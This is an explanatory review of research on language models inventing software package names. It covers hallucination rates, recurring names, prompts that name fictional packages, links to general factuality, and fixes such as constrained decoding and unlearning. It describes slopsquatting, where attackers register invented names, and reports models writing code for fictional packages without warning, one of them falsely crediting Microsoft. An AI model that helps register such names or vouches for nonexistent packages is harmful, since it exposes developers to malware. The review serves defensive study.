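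Package-name tests create the opposite incentive from right-or-wrong grading, because their usual rates never penalise a model for withholding code. A tester could correct this by giving one point for each response with code and no hallucinated package, zero for a refusal, and minus one for a response with a hallucinated package. From Churilov's figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score about 94 out of 100, DeepSeek V3.2 93, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76 and GPT-5.4-mini 64. GPT-5.4-mini would then fall from first place, its rank on the per-response rate, to last. This scheme probably underrates GPT-5.4-mini by giving no credit for a correct "none", and probably inflates every model's score by giving full credit to code that names only real packages but doesn't work.

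## What package-name tests have found

In published tests, package hallucination rates range from below 1% to above 90%, depending on the model, the prompts and what the tester counts. On natural prompts, leading models of 2025 and early 2026 invent about 4–5% of the packages they name, roughly the same as commercial models did in 2024. Small open models invent far more, and most tested models do badly when the prompt itself names a nonexistent package.

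### Models of 2023 and 2024

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 on natural prompts. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these mentions (19.7%) were hallucinations. The hallucinations included 205,474 different names, so each invented name appeared about twice on average.

The overall rate mostly reflects the 13 open models, which had a combined rate of 21.7%. The three OpenAI models had a combined rate of 5.2%, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had 3.59%. The best open model, the smallest version of DeepSeek Coder, had 13.63%. Models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent more packages. Rates were about 10% higher on questions and packages that had become popular in the past year, which the models' training data may have barely covered.

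Few of the invented Python names looked like typing errors. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn each name into the nearest real one (`flask` and `flash`, for example, are one edit apart). Only 13% of the names were within two edits of a real package, and 49% were at least six edits away. Confusion between languages may explain some of the names, since 8.7% of them were real JavaScript packages. Almost none were the names of deleted packages.

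Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024, mostly on natural prompts but also on some induced ones. They counted the share of responses with at least one hallucinated package, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 19.7%. The lowest was 0.22%, for Nemotron-Llama-3.1 on both JavaScript and Rust, and the highest was 46.15%, for Granite-3.0 on Python. GPT-4o, the only closed model, had rates of 1.76% on JavaScript, 3.52% on Python and 10.99% on Rust.

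Larger models generally had lower hallucination rates, but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 22.8% across the three languages, compared with 15.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Nemotron-Llama-3.1 and Dracarys, which other companies made from the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 1.8% and 12.8%. The later stages of training can therefore change the rate more than a large difference in size.

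### Names that recur

To measure how often invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts on which a model had invented a Python package and repeated each one ten times. The original name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. In 58% of cases it came back more than once.

An attacker who sees an invented package name once has a better than even chance of seeing it repeatedly. But the test used identical wording each time, and real users phrase the same request in different ways, so the test probably overstates how often one name would reach many people.

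When Spracklen and colleagues restricted four models to their more probable words at each step, the hallucination rate rose slightly. These recurring names must therefore often have been among the most likely continuations, rather than the result of unlucky random choices.

Models could often recognise package names they had invented. Spracklen and colleagues gave each model a mix of real and invented names from its own output and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a mid-sized DeepSeek model answered correctly more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. A model may thus invent a name while writing code but reject the same name when asked about it directly.

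### Frontier models of 2025 and early 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the natural prompts on five newer models. Four of them came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the first half of 2025. In the corrected version, the overall rates run from 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions. Every model had a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
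|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The best of these rates is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study, so on these figures commercial models made no clear progress in about two years. But the comparison is rough, because Churilov took package names from the code itself instead of asking the models for lists, and the newer models may have trained on the prompts.

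Churilov tested one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and its rate is within the range of the commercial ones. He concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier. But DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the open models in the 2024 study, so his results don't show that small open models have caught up.

Prompts based on questions and packages popular in 2023 still caused more errors than prompts based on those popular earlier. The error rates were 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions, and 5.44% against 4.79% for requests based on package descriptions. For the models of 2024, this could be because their training data ended too early, but that is unlikely for models released in 2025 or 2026. Perhaps people have written less about the newer packages.

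Churilov cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. In earlier versions of his paper, he attributed the difference partly to Haiku's use of extended thinking, but he withdrew this claim after finding that his program had never turned extended thinking on.

### Names that several models share

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family and presumably had similar training data.

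The five newer models had 104 invented names in common. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of all hallucinated mentions. Most invented names are rare and specific to one model, but a few are common and appear in nearly every model's output.

Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, so as a group they look more like near-misses than the invented names of 2024 did. Some of this resemblance is coincidence, because the registries hold so many names. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 were within two edits of a real package, but he judged that measure too loose to mean much.

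He suggests two reasons why different companies' models invent the same names. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by its module name, and the companies all collect mostly the same tutorials. Models may also extend a naming convention too far, as with the Ember module `@ember/service`. If either explanation is right, one company can't easily fix the problem for the others.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different package names, and both models invented 344 of them (34%). The average overlap for all pairs of models was 22%. This pair's higher overlap could result from shared training data or similar naming habits, but the names alone aren't enough to tell which.

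An attacker can't register every shared name. PyPI's security team and Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware, reviewed the uncorrected list for Churilov. They found that outsiders could register 41 of its PyPI names and 12 of its npm names. The registries' rules blocked the rest, or somebody already owned them. Nobody has repeated the review for the corrected list.

### Small open models

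Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, using natural prompts that asked for a list of packages instead of code. Hallucination rates were much higher than those of the frontier models, even with standard-library modules counted as valid. They ranged from 16.1% of mentions for Mistral-7b to 47.9% for Qwen-1.5b.

Within each family, the larger model did better:

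| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 38.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 47.9% | 27.6% |

Model size therefore seems to matter a lot for very small models but less consistently for large ones, judging by the results for Llama 3.1 and the two Claude models.

These small models are popular because they run on a laptop or a company's own server. Some organisations choose them for security, to avoid sending their code to an outside provider. Krishna and colleagues point out that this choice may expose them to more invented packages.

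### Python, JavaScript and Rust

Spracklen and colleagues found higher hallucination rates in JavaScript than in Python (21.3% against 15.8%), but Churilov found the reverse. He suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which are less consistent.

The way testers collect names may be a better explanation. Krishna and colleagues tested models from 2024, much older than Churilov's, and also found more hallucination in Python (23.1% of responses) than in JavaScript (14.7%). Both studies took names from code. The studies that asked models for lists found more hallucination in JavaScript. In Djire and colleagues' study, models invented 28.4% of JavaScript packages and 24.7% of Python packages (calculated from their table), although the order varied from model to model. Import lines may raise the Python rate because module names often differ from package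 names, and Churilov could remove only the more common mismatches.

Part of any difference in results between programming languages may also come from the size of their registries rather than how much the models know. In January 2025, npm had about 3.4 million packages, PyPI about 600,000, and crates.io, the registry for the programming language Rust, about 170,000. A plausible made-up name is therefore more likely to match a real package by chance in npm than in crates.io.

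Hallucination rates for Rust packages are usually high. In Djire and colleagues' study, small models invented about 44% of the Rust packages they listed, though Qwen-1.5b alone produced more than half of the invented ones.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied Rust packages, called crates, in more detail. They used 2,794 natural prompts from Stack Overflow, GitHub and crate descriptions. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, made 48,494 references to crates, of which 22.23% counted as hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%.

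These rates would make leading commercial models no better than small open ones, which contradicts most other results. They are probably too high because of how the names were collected. The extraction rules treat whatever precedes a double colon as a possible crate name. For example, they extract `thread` from `thread::spawn`, and `thread` is the most common "hallucination" in the study. But `thread` is a module in Rust's standard library, and `thread::spawn` is correct code if the program contains the line `use std::thread;`. Zheng and colleagues report that 45% of the hallucinations are misused modules, not made-up crates. Unless their count accounts for `use` lines like this one, some of those modules were used correctly.

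Other common names in the study also look like extraction errors. Five of the top ten, including `tu32` and `trefcell`, are standard Rust type names with a "t" in front. A tab character, written `\t`, would leave that "t" if it lost its backslash. The study also lists `httpresponse` as a near-miss for the crate `http-response`, but `HttpResponse` is a type in a widely used Rust library.

Two further results support this explanation. The rate barely changed with model size, from 20.4% for a model with half a billion parameters to 20.1% for one with 32 billion. It also stayed at about 21% for the 32-billion-parameter model at every temperature from 0 to 5. In the 2024 study, by contrast, open models at the highest temperatures generated more nonexistent Python packages than real ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this stability to Rust, but it could equally mean that the extraction program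 finds about the same number of false crates in any Rust code.

A reference in Rust code is also less directly dangerous than an install command. Rust's package manager downloads a crate only if the project lists it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, so an invented name that appears only in the code causes a build error.

### Prompts that name a package that doesn't exist

All the results so far come entirely or mostly from natural prompts. Rates are far higher with induced prompts. Djire and colleagues collected 2,000 package names that other models had invented, 1,000 for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript, and told the eight small models to install and use them. They used the same names for Ruby and Rust.

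The table compares the rates for JavaScript, as a share of package mentions:

| Model | Natural prompts | Induced prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 7.6% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-6.7b | 10.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma-4b | 14.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama-8b | 24.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen-3b | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 30.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-1b | 33.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-1.5b | 40.4% | 65.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in hallucination rates on induced prompts as up to 45 percentage points, but its tables show larger rises, including 74 points for Gemma-4b in JavaScript. A low rate on natural prompts was also a poor predictor of a low rate on induced ones. Gemma-4b had the third-lowest rate on natural prompts and the highest on induced ones. Qwen-1.5b had the highest rate on natural prompts and the lowest on induced ones, though its rate still rose by 25 points.

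The denominator affects these comparisons too. Djire and colleagues describe Rust as the language most resistant to induced prompts and Ruby as the least. Mistral-7b's rate was 46.6% in Rust and 76.6% in Ruby, but it made more references to invented packages in Rust (1,361) than in Ruby (1,220). The Rust rate was lower because the model also named many more real packages, which doesn't reduce the risk of installing the invented ones. Five of the eight models named more invented packages in Rust than in Ruby.

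*Refusing the Impossible* also tested larger models. It gave 270 impossible requests to 17 open models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests named a package, function or protocol that doesn't exist, while others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. A language model judged the responses using a note on why each request was impossible. Its judgments matched people's labels on 130 of the 138 responses the researchers checked.

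The models tried to fulfil 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Size helped much more with impossible tasks than with nonexistent things:

| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% |
| Names something plausible that doesn't exist | 88% | 61% |

For npm packages and Rust crates, the largest models still went along with 85% of the requests. A larger model may be able to work out that a task is impossible, but it can't tell by reasoning alone whether somebody has published a package.

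A model that rarely makes up packages may still accept almost any plausible name from a user. In Churilov's test on natural prompts, only 2.66% of DeepSeek V3.2's responses contained an invented package, but in *Refusing the Impossible*, the model accepted all 22 nonexistent npm packages and Rust crates. DeepSeek may have switched models during Churilov's test, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

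Models were much better at spotting misspellings than fictional packages. They corrected or rejected a misspelled name 86% of the time, but wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional package 94% of the time. A misspelling probably stands out because it resembles a name that the model knows well. A plausible name for an unfamiliar package looks like the name of any other package that the model has seen only a few times.

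Models also hallucinated 21 percentage points more often when the same kind of task was worded as routine work, such as writing an example for internal documentation, than when it was worded as a question. A tester who phrases every prompt as a question may therefore underestimate the rate.

Two thirds of the hallucinated responses contained no warning. The researchers also counted a response as a hallucination if it warned that a package might not exist but then used it anyway. The best model overall, MiniMax-M3, still hallucinated on 23% of the requests. When asked about an invented package for removing dangerous code from web pages, it attributed the package to Microsoft, which might persuade a user not to check whether it exists.

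On 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, the 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. Their failure to refuse impossible requests therefore didn't generally come from a trade-off between answering those and wrongly refusing valid ones. They could probably refuse far more often without becoming unhelpful.

The study included no closed models, so it doesn't show how current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would respond. Its npm and Rust results also rest on only 22 prompts per model. Among the models it did test, the dotenv-vault-lite request misled 16 of 17, and 33 of the 270 requests misled at least 16.

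### Registrations of invented names

The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether slopsquatting would work by publishing a harmless package under a name that language models had invented. According to Spracklen and colleagues, users downloaded it, and other projects came to depend on it. The dependencies are stronger evidence than the downloads, because automated scanners and mirrors also download new packages.

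Spracklen and colleagues considered publishing empty packages themselves but decided against it because they thought it would mislead users, waste the registry's resources and possibly break its terms of service.

Others have registered names to protect people. Krishna and colleagues found a harmless placeholder called `arangodb` in RubyGems, Ruby's package registry. The package's description is a warning to anyone who installs it that they failed to check whether their ChatGPT-written code referred to a real package.

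These cases show that the attack is possible, but not how common it is. To better estimate its frequency, Churilov checked how many of the 2,282 names invented in April 2026 had since appeared in a registry. By 7 November, somebody had registered 25 of them, or about 1.1%.

He did not infer a motive from a registration, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. He identified one of the 25 as malware, which npm had already removed. Another was openly a reservation, and a third was an empty package. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The study also has no comparison group of similar names that no model had invented. Developers who had never seen a model's suggestion may have chosen some of the 25, since models tend to invent names that a person might also reasonably choose.

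### An accidental publication

An accident also gave Churilov a chance to test whether publishing invented names encourages attackers. On 29 April 2026, he privately sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket, and the next day he uploaded it to a public repository by mistake. He noticed in July, but copies remained available until November, and one is still in someone else's repository.

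Of the 104 published names, 1 was registered (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). If attackers had used the list, they should have registered a larger share of the published names.

The shared names are more common than the rest, so the main test compared them with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

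The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. But the usual rate is only about 1%, so publication could have tripled it without the test detecting the change. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. The result is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, and Churilov now prints only names that outsiders can't register.

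### Malware history and coding agents

Package names that once hosted malware may be a more immediate problem than new names. Models suggested at least 23 of them, 13 in npm and 10 in PyPI. Most wouldn't add to a hallucination rate, because npm's placeholders pass a check that the package exists and Churilov classed some of the removed PyPI packages as unknown.

The rates in this section come from models that answered without access to a registry. Many programmers now use coding agents, which can search for a package, try to install it and read the error message if it doesn't exist. Churilov left agents out of his study and notes that such searches could eliminate hallucinations. Schipper checked his own agents' install commands and found no invented names, which is consistent with this. But one developer's projects are too few to estimate a rate, and he may have worked mostly with well-known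 packages.

An agent that checks the registry will detect an unregistered package name, but it may miss one that an attacker registered yesterday, because the lookup and installation both succeed. If the agent has permission to install packages by itself, the attacker's code may run before anyone has read the name.

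## Whether package-name results predict wider factuality

A registry lookup is easy and needs no judging model, so the package hallucination rate would be a convenient measure of hallucination in general. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Ghostbusters* that package hallucinations "serve as an unofficial benchmark for hallucination progress". If they are right, a model that rarely invents packages should also rarely invent birthdays or court cases, and vice versa.

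There are theoretical reasons to expect some link between package-name results and wider factuality, but little evidence of one. Several methods sharply reduce the rate of hallucinated package names, and at least one reduces it to zero while leaving the model's other knowledge unchanged.

### Rare facts as a shared cause

The argument for a link between package-name results and wider factuality starts from the theorem about pretraining errors, which sets a lower limit on how often a model generates errors. The limit is twice the model's error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones, minus two terms that are usually small.

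Suppose programmers ask for a certain kind of package. There are 100 suitable packages, each of which makes up 1% of the answers in the training text, and 10,000 plausible names that belong to no package. The theorem's threshold is 1 divided by the number of wrong answers, or 0.01%. After training, the model gives 80 of the real names a probability of 1% each. It can't distinguish the other 20 from the invented names, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 10,020, which gives each about 0.002%.

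In the sorting task, the model accepts the 80 names it knows and rejects the rest. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid half of the pile and makes no mistakes on the invented half, so its sorting error rate is 10%. Miscalibration is zero, because the 80 accepted names have a total probability of 80% both in the model and in the training text. The limit is therefore:

2 × 10% − (100 ÷ 10,000) − 0 = 19%

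The model actually invents a name in just under 20% of its answers.

The theorem works because each kind of sorting error affects what the model generates. If the model labels real names that were common in training as invented, it must have moved their probability elsewhere, and unless it is miscalibrated, most of that probability has gone to invented names. If it labels an invented name as real, that name has a probability above the threshold, so the model will sometimes generate it.

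The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. It would then give a probability of 20% to an answer that never appears in this training text, so its miscalibration would be 20% and the limit would fall below zero. OpenAI therefore considers hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Pretraining keeps miscalibration low because it teaches a model to scale probabilities up or down when that would improve its predictions. Later training has other goals. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Most models in package-name tests have had later training, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them.

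A second theorem in the same paper connects errors to rare facts. It applies to arbitrary facts, where no pattern helps the model to work out the answer:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − (2 ÷ wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The limit holds with at least 99% probability. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and miscalibration is zero, the limit is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The singleton rate indicates how much the model has never seen, because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of items that appear once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

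Package names probably behave like this to some extent. Many packages appear in few places, and models make more errors on requests about recently popular packages. But the theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, whereas several packages may do the same job, and a package's name often describes what it does. The theorem also treats every other answer as an error, but a package-name test passes any real package. A model's package hallucination rate could therefore be well below its singleton rate.

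Invented package names also recur more often than expected under the theory of arbitrary facts. When asked three times for a researcher's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. But when Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, the same name often appeared all ten times. In the example above, each invented name has a probability of 0.002% and would almost never recur. A name that appears ten times out of ten has a very high probability, so the model has probably learned a false pattern rather than only lacking a fact.

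OpenAI attributes some errors to poor models rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Other errors come from false statements in the training text, or from questions unlike anything in it. Package hallucinations may have several of these causes, and a model could be prone to one but not another.

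Even where rarity is the main cause, it affects each type of fact separately. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, offers its lower limit as an explanation for why models hallucinate different types of facts at different rates. A model trained on a lot of code and few court reports could have a low singleton rate for packages and a high one for legal cases. Rarity also has little to do with whether a model copies a date correctly from a document in its prompt. The theory thus supports a shared cause for some errors, but it doesn't predict similar error rates across subjects.

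### Recognising invented names

The sorting task in the theorem resembles Spracklen and colleagues' test of whether four models could tell real package names from invented ones. For each model, the table compares the results for names from its own output with its package hallucination rate. A model that made no mistakes would have a precision and recall of 1.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Package hallucination rate |
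|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 5.76% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 16.14% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 26.28% |

The models that were better at recognising invented names also invented fewer of them. With four models, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only one time in 24.

The results can't be put directly into the theorem, though. GPT-4 Turbo apparently misjudged about 11% of the names, which would imply a hallucination rate of at least 22%, six times the rate Spracklen and colleagues measured. The theorem's sorting task uses random errors, while the models had already found these invented names plausible. The models also answered in words, whereas the theorem uses the probabilities they assign.

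Recognising invented package names can help a model produce fewer of them. When Spracklen and colleagues had each model check its own package names and try again if it rejected any, DeepSeek's hallucination rate fell from 16.14% to 13.04%. CodeLlama's fell only from 26.28% to 25.51%, because it seldom rejected a name. The test covered only packages, so it is not evidence that package-name results are linked to accuracy on other kinds of facts.

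### Correlation with coding benchmarks

Krishna and colleagues compared package hallucination rates with scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark that runs short functions written by a model to check that they work. Across ten models, the correlation was −0.79, so models that solved more problems tended to invent fewer packages. Krishna and colleagues conclude that coding benchmarks can serve as "efficient proxies" for the risk of package hallucination.

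They report a much weaker correlation of −0.29 with MBPP, another set of short Python problems, but this figure appears to be a mistake. Recalculating it from the scores in their table gives −0.70, and the same calculation for HumanEval reproduces their −0.79. The link is probably more consistent across coding benchmarks than they thought.

The HumanEval correlation is still imprecise because it is based on only ten models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.32. The two models with the lowest package rates, Nemotron-Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, also have the highest HumanEval scores. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.60 across the other eight models and is not statistically significant.

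A correlation of this size also allows large exceptions. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved 80.5% of the HumanEval problems and its offshoot Nemotron-Llama-3.1 solved 83.5%, but their average package hallucination rates were 22.8% and 1.8%. A tester who relied on HumanEval would have expected the two models to have similar hallucination rates.

Some of the correlation may reflect general ability. Larger models tended to invent packages less often, and they usually do better on many other tests. Training specifically for code didn't seem to help. The six coding models invented packages in 26.9% of responses on average, compared with 13.6% for the five general-purpose models, although this difference was not significant once Krishna and colleagues excluded GPT-4o.

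If package-name hallucination rates partly reflect a model's general ability, they might also correlate with its factual recall. But HumanEval can't confirm this, because it tests whether code works, not whether a model's statements are true.

### The same models on other factuality tests

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters appear both in Krishna and colleagues' study and in NonExistentRefusal, the HalluLens task about invented subjects. The two tests rank them in opposite orders:

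| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an invented package | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Invented names accepted, made by mixing real ones | 66% | 20% |
| Invented names accepted, made up by models | 19% | 7% |

GPT-4o invented packages less often than Llama-3.1-8B but was about three times as likely to accept a package that someone else had made up. Llama-3.1-8B's general caution explains part of this, but such caution doesn't necessarily carry over to code, where a model has to name packages to be useful.

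Mistral-7B is a similar case. It had the lowest package hallucination rate of the eight small models that Djire and colleagues tested, but it accepted 95% of the mixed names in NonExistentRefusal. (The two studies may have used different versions of the model.)

Tests of general factuality don't always agree with each other either. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had equal accuracy on AA-Omniscience at its launch, but GPT-5 was 15 points ahead on FACTS Grounding. GPT-5 was also one of the judges on FACTS Grounding, but that probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

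Models rank more similarly on closely related tasks. In NonExistentRefusal, GPT-4o, Mistral-7B and two Llama models ranked in the same order on both kinds of invented names, even though the acceptance rates were very different. A package-name result is therefore more likely to predict results on a similar test, such as one for invented web addresses, than on a test that uses summaries. Consistent with this, Spracklen and colleagues found that models with higher hallucination rates in Python also tended to have higher rates in JavaScript.

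Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample to the reverse inference, from general factuality to package names. In 2025 it had the highest score on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding, but in Churilov's package-name test it ranked third of five models by hallucination rate per package mention and last by rate per response. That test compared it with newer models, so the result doesn't show that it invented package names unusually often for its generation.

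Ranking all five of Churilov's models on a recall test and a document test would not settle the question. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking by chance once in 120 times. In about 4% of cases, the rankings would either match or differ only by a swap of two neighbours. A weaker match than that would not count as evidence of a positive link, but it would not rule one out.

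The ranking of these five models by package rate also depends on the denominator. The rank correlation between the rate per mention and the rate per response is −0.3, although both come from the same responses, so a ranking from a recall test could not agree with both. A tester would need about 29 models, preferably from many different developers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

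Results over time also suggest a weak link. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen et al.) cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on factuality benchmarks by 45–80%, but the package hallucination rates of leading models have barely changed since 2024. OpenAI was describing its own product, and the comparison of package rates is rough, but the two measures don't seem to have improved together.

### Dependence on items and wording

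Before a package-name test can predict anything else, it should at least predict the result of another package-name test. Two models took part in both the original test by Spracklen and colleagues and a later one, HFuzzer, in which one language model writes 1,000 requests for another. *PackMonitor* reports the HFuzzer results:

| Model | Original prompts, per package | HFuzzer, per package | HFuzzer, per response |
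|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 8.39% | 11.60% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 6.27% | 2.70% |

CodeLlama did much worse than DeepSeek-Coder on the original prompts but better on HFuzzer, especially when measured per response, because all 63 of its invented package names came from 27 responses. The two tests use different prompts and collect names differently, and a model's hallucination rate depends on both, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either test is wrong.

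The form of the request also matters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tested three models on Python tasks that often led them to invent packages. When asked to list packages, the models invented 44% of the names on average. On a sample of the same tasks, the rate was 33% when they wrote install commands and 26% when they wrote code. Part of this drop comes from selection, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the models did badly when listing packages.

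Smaller differences in wording, such as that between a routine request and a question in *Refusing the Impossible*, can have similar effects. General factuality tests have the same weakness, since a model may answer a question differently when the question is part of a longer request.

Even on a fixed set of problems, a model's score can differ between studies. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 51.4% of the HumanEval problems when Spracklen and colleagues tested it and 72.6% in the tests for *PackMonitor*. The difference may come from the settings or from Spracklen and colleagues' use of compressed models.

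This instability limits how strong any measured correlation can be:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the correlation between two equivalent versions of the same test. If the true correlation between package hallucination and general factuality were 0.8 and both tests had a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation would be only 0.4. A weak measured correlation may therefore mean that noise in the tests is obscuring a stronger link, but a tester who has only the noisy results can't use that link.

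### Methods that reduce package hallucinations

Attempts to reduce package hallucinations allow a more direct test. If a model's package hallucination rate reflects how factual it is, a change that lowers the rate should also make the model more reliable about other things. The table shows results from four studies, whose rates and scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Method | Model | Package hallucination rate | Coding score |
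|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.14% → 2.66% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| Fine-tuning | CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% → 10.27% | 19.6% → 16.4% |
| Restriction to real names | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% → 0% | 72.6% → 72.6% |
| Model editing | Qwen3-8B | 45.6% → 9.3% | 23.3% → 21.9% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

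The coding score is the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved on its first attempt, except for unlearning, where it is the average of four coding benchmarks. None of the studies tested the models on general facts or on faithfulness to a document.

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama on about 560,000 of the models' own responses, with all hallucinated packages removed. DeepSeek-Coder's package hallucination rate fell below that of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in their study, but it solved only half as many HumanEval problems as before. Krishna and colleagues found that lower package hallucination rates correlate with better coding, which would have suggested the opposite result.

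The tests for *PackMonitor* confirmed that fine-tuning harmed the models' coding ability. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7% after fine-tuning, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%, a much larger drop than in the original study. The fine-tuned models also often failed to follow HFuzzer's formatting instructions. They had probably become too specialised in listing packages.

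Spracklen and colleagues also tried adding relevant facts to the prompt. They stored 65,000 statements about which packages suit which questions, and gave the model the five closest to each request. This reduced the package hallucination rate to 12.24% for DeepSeek-Coder and 13.40% for CodeLlama. On HFuzzer, a similar method slightly raised Qwen2.5-Coder's rate, from 3.25% to 3.33%.

**Restriction to real names.** *PackMonitor* describes a program that monitors a model's output for `pip install`. When the model begins to write a package name after that command, the program blocks any token that could not lead to a name on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. It lets the name end only when it matches a full name on the list. Otherwise, a model might write `google-protobuf`, which resembles the import name `google.protobuf` but wasn't on the list.

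With this restriction, all five models tested had a hallucination rate of 0%, which was guaranteed because the program prevents them from writing unlisted names. Their HumanEval scores didn't change, because the restriction applies only after an install command.

The model may still name the wrong package. If it starts to write a name that doesn't exist, the program forces it to finish with a real name that begins the same way, whatever that package does. The restriction also doesn't yet cover import lines or dependency files, so the model could still invent packages there.

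In a study of model editing, Liu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that most affect its preference for invented package names over real ones. They then trained small additions to the five most influential parts, using only 50 prompts at a time. The training made real names more likely and invented names less likely, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original's.

The average hallucination rate across three models fell by 65% on new requests for lists of packages and by 34% for install commands, but by only 13% in code. DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell from 44.1% to 17.1% in lists, but only from 26.4% to 25.4% in code. If an improvement in listing packages hardly carries over to writing code that uses them, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to questions about birthdays or legal cases.

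Some of Liu and colleagues' comparison methods reached low package hallucination rates by damaging the model. After one such edit, Llama 3.1 had a rate of 0% in install commands because it no longer named any packages. Contrastive decoding had a milder version of this problem in Djire and colleagues' study, where it made models name fewer real packages as well as fewer invented ones. Their additional measure, package utility, also concerned only packages.

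The unlearning method in *LLM Ghostbusters* has the model write code, checks its package names against PyPI, and trains it on the results. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the surrounding words close to the original. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. In one comparison, the final hallucination rate was 3.9% with rewording and 12.7% without it, so without rewording the model had partly learned to avoid inventing names only in response to particular prompts.

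The smaller DeepSeek model lost no coding ability on average, which suggests that the damage from fine-tuning was avoidable. But the improvement was tested only on 40 reworded versions of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that it survives a change of wording but not whether it extends to new tasks.

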